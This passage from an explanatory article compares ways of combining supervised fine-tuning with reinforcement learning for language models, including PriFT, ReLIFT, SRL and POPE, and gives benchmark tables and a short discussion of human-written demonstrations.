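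One version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by its probability under the frozen model. The other, PriFT-mass, trains on a token only if that token and all those no more likely than it have a combined probability of at least 50% under the frozen model. Suppose the three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the demonstration contains the second, PriFT-mass ignores it, because the second and third add up to only 40%. The most likely token always counts, even when its probability is low, so PriFT-mass keeps more of the difficult tokens in the training data than weighting by probability would.

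These are the average results on mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B-Base, before and after reinforcement learning:

| SFT method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

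DFT shows the same kind of reversal that Kang and colleagues found. It was 13 points ahead of ordinary SFT after fine-tuning but 3 points behind after reinforcement learning. Pass@16 would not have predicted this, because DFT was slightly ahead there too. The order can also depend on the model, since DFT finished ahead of ordinary SFT when Wang, Salzmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

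PriFT-mass gave the best average accuracy after reinforcement learning, but models trained with PriFT-prob or ordinary SFT solved slightly more problems at least once in 16 attempts. A developer planning another round of reinforcement learning might prefer one of those two methods. Like DFT, PriFT is probably less useful for teaching something new, and the researchers leave for future work tasks where the starting model has little prior knowledge.

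### Using demonstrations during reinforcement learning

A developer can instead use demonstrations during the reinforcement learning stage. Jiang and colleagues describe a rapid move towards such methods between 2023 and 2025. Some methods add an imitation loss to the reward-based loss, some switch between the two, and some have the model continue from the start of an expert's solution.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first compared reinforcement learning and SFT on questions of different difficulty. Reinforcement learning worked better on questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve fairly often. SFT worked better on questions the model had failed in all eight attempts, but it left the model unable to solve some of the easier questions it could solve before.

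Their method, ReLIFT, therefore reserves demonstrations for the hardest questions. The model trains mainly by reinforcement learning, but when all eight of its attempts at a question fail, the software adds a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 to a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the model does one step of SFT on it. As the model improves, it fails fewer questions on all eight attempts, so SFT becomes rarer. ReLIFT used 13% of the demonstrations that ordinary SFT did. Its answers averaged about 1,100 tokens, compared with about 10,200 after SFT.

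Deng and colleagues' method, supervised reinforcement learning (SRL), turns demonstrations into a reward. Software splits each expert solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. The reward depends on how closely that step matches the expert's:

reward = 2M / T

The reward is 2M/T, where M is the length of the matching passages and T is the combined length of the two steps. If the expert's step has 40 characters, the model's has 50 and 36 of them match, the reward is 0.8. The model can therefore learn from a problem even if it never reaches the right final answer. The reward does not depend on the reasoning before each step, so the model does not have to imitate the expert's. But the method needs solutions that divide into clear steps, and text matching can give a low reward to a good step that differs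 from the expert's.

In POPE, Qu and colleagues use the demonstration only as a hint. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a known solution that let the model succeed at least once. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on each problem both with and without this opening. The loss excluded the opening, so the model did not learn to copy it.

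Practice with hints also helped the model solve problems without them. Qu and colleagues think this happens because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, and so learn other ways to reach the useful starting point. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as expected if their explanation is right.

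The table shows results after all training. The POPE figures come from *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, a summary of the work by DeepLearning.AI.

| Method | Test | Reinforcement learning alone | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | Average of six benchmarks | 45.5% | 51.1% |
| SRL, then RLVR | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| POPE | AIME 2025 | 49.6% | 53.1% |
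| POPE | HMMT 2025 (mathematics competition) | 31.0% | 37.8% |

All three methods improved on reinforcement learning alone, but a developer also needs to know whether they beat a good SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues did not include that sequence in their main comparison, and Deng and colleagues included a version that was easy to beat because its SFT stage had badly damaged the model. In a comparison by Wang, Gu and colleagues, three other methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning scored 52.1%, 53.6% and 54.8%. Ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 53.7%, and CurioSFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 58.7%. On this evidence, improving the SFT stage can help at least as much as merging the two stages.

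### Human demonstrations of open-ended tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and models wrote most of the demonstrations. Deng and colleagues also tested SRL on software repairs. Their model fixed 8.6% of problems, and an earlier model trained by SFT fixed 4.2%, but the two learned from different demonstrations, and neither had reinforcement learning based on whether the repair worked. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues tested PriFT on programming and medical questions, but only as a form of SFT.

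The basic mechanism should also apply when people write the demonstrations, since the loss is the same. Qu and colleagues saw it with human-written mathematics solutions. A model that has memorised the emails its contractors wrote will probably also generate little variety during reinforcement learning.

The consequences may be milder for open-ended tasks, though, because a reward model can usually rank several emails even when all of them are mediocre. Low variety would then slow learning without stopping it. Contractors on a team also write in many different ways, so a model trained on their work for one or two epochs may keep more variety than one trained on the output of a single reasoning model. InstructGPT leaves this question open because OpenAI did not report starting reinforcement learning from the models it had fine-tuned for 16 epochs.

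Choosing a checkpoint is also harder for such tasks, because pass@k requires a definition of a correct answer. A developer could instead sample 64 responses to each prompt and record the highest reward-model score. But reward models make mistakes, and the highest score may belong to the response that the model overrates most.
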